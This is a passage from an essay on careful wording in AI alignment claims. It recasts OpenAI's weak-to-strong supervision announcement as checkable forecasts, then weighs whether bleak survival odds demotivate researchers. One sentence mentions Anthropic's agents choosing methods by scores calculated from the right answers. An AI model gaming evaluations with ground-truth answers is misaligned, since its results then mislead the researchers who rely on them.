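Careful wording can stop readers from mistaking a hope for a finding. OpenAI announced in 2023 that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities". It could have written this instead:

On questions with two possible answers, our best method closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap between a very weak teacher and full supervision, but on chatbot preferences students usually closed only about 10 per cent. We think there is a 25 per cent chance that, within three years, a method developed without access to the right answers will close more than half of the gap on chatbot preferences. We hope such methods will eventually let people draw out what more capable models know.

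The 25 per cent figure is invented, but OpenAI's researchers could have supplied their own. Readers can check the first sentence against the experiment and score the second after three years. The second sentence's condition about the right answers excludes methods like the ones Anthropic's agents chose using scores calculated from those answers. Readers learn from the third sentence why the researchers care about the work, but it gives them no reason to think the work will succeed.

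A journalist could still quote only the hope, and the researchers could still inflate the forecast. But the researchers would have to put the inflated number in writing, and anyone could later compare it with what happened.

### When accurate odds are discouraging

An honest estimate of the odds can make people give up. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's bleak odds for the sake of argument, but finds his way of presenting them demotivating and depressing. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* says that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing. A reader commenting on *A Dialogue on Doublethink* says that many people who care about clear thinking are "motivation-limited, not accuracy-limited". These are personal impressions, and none of the writers measured the effect of accurate odds on researchers' work, but the problem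 is plausible and Pettit also takes it seriously.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to aim for something achievable, which he defined as improving humanity's log odds of survival. By this measure, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, because each roughly doubles the odds. This could help someone feel that small gains are worthwhile, but it would be a bad way to choose between projects, since the second improvement adds 17 percentage points and the first adds only one.

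Low odds also don't have to be discouraging when the stakes are high, as Christiano's return to the Alignment Research Center shows. Another researcher who finds a 10 per cent chance hard to live with can review her credence once a month, or whenever an important result arrives, and concentrate on the work in between. If even that is too discouraging, a colleague can keep the estimate and decide when anyone should rely on the method.
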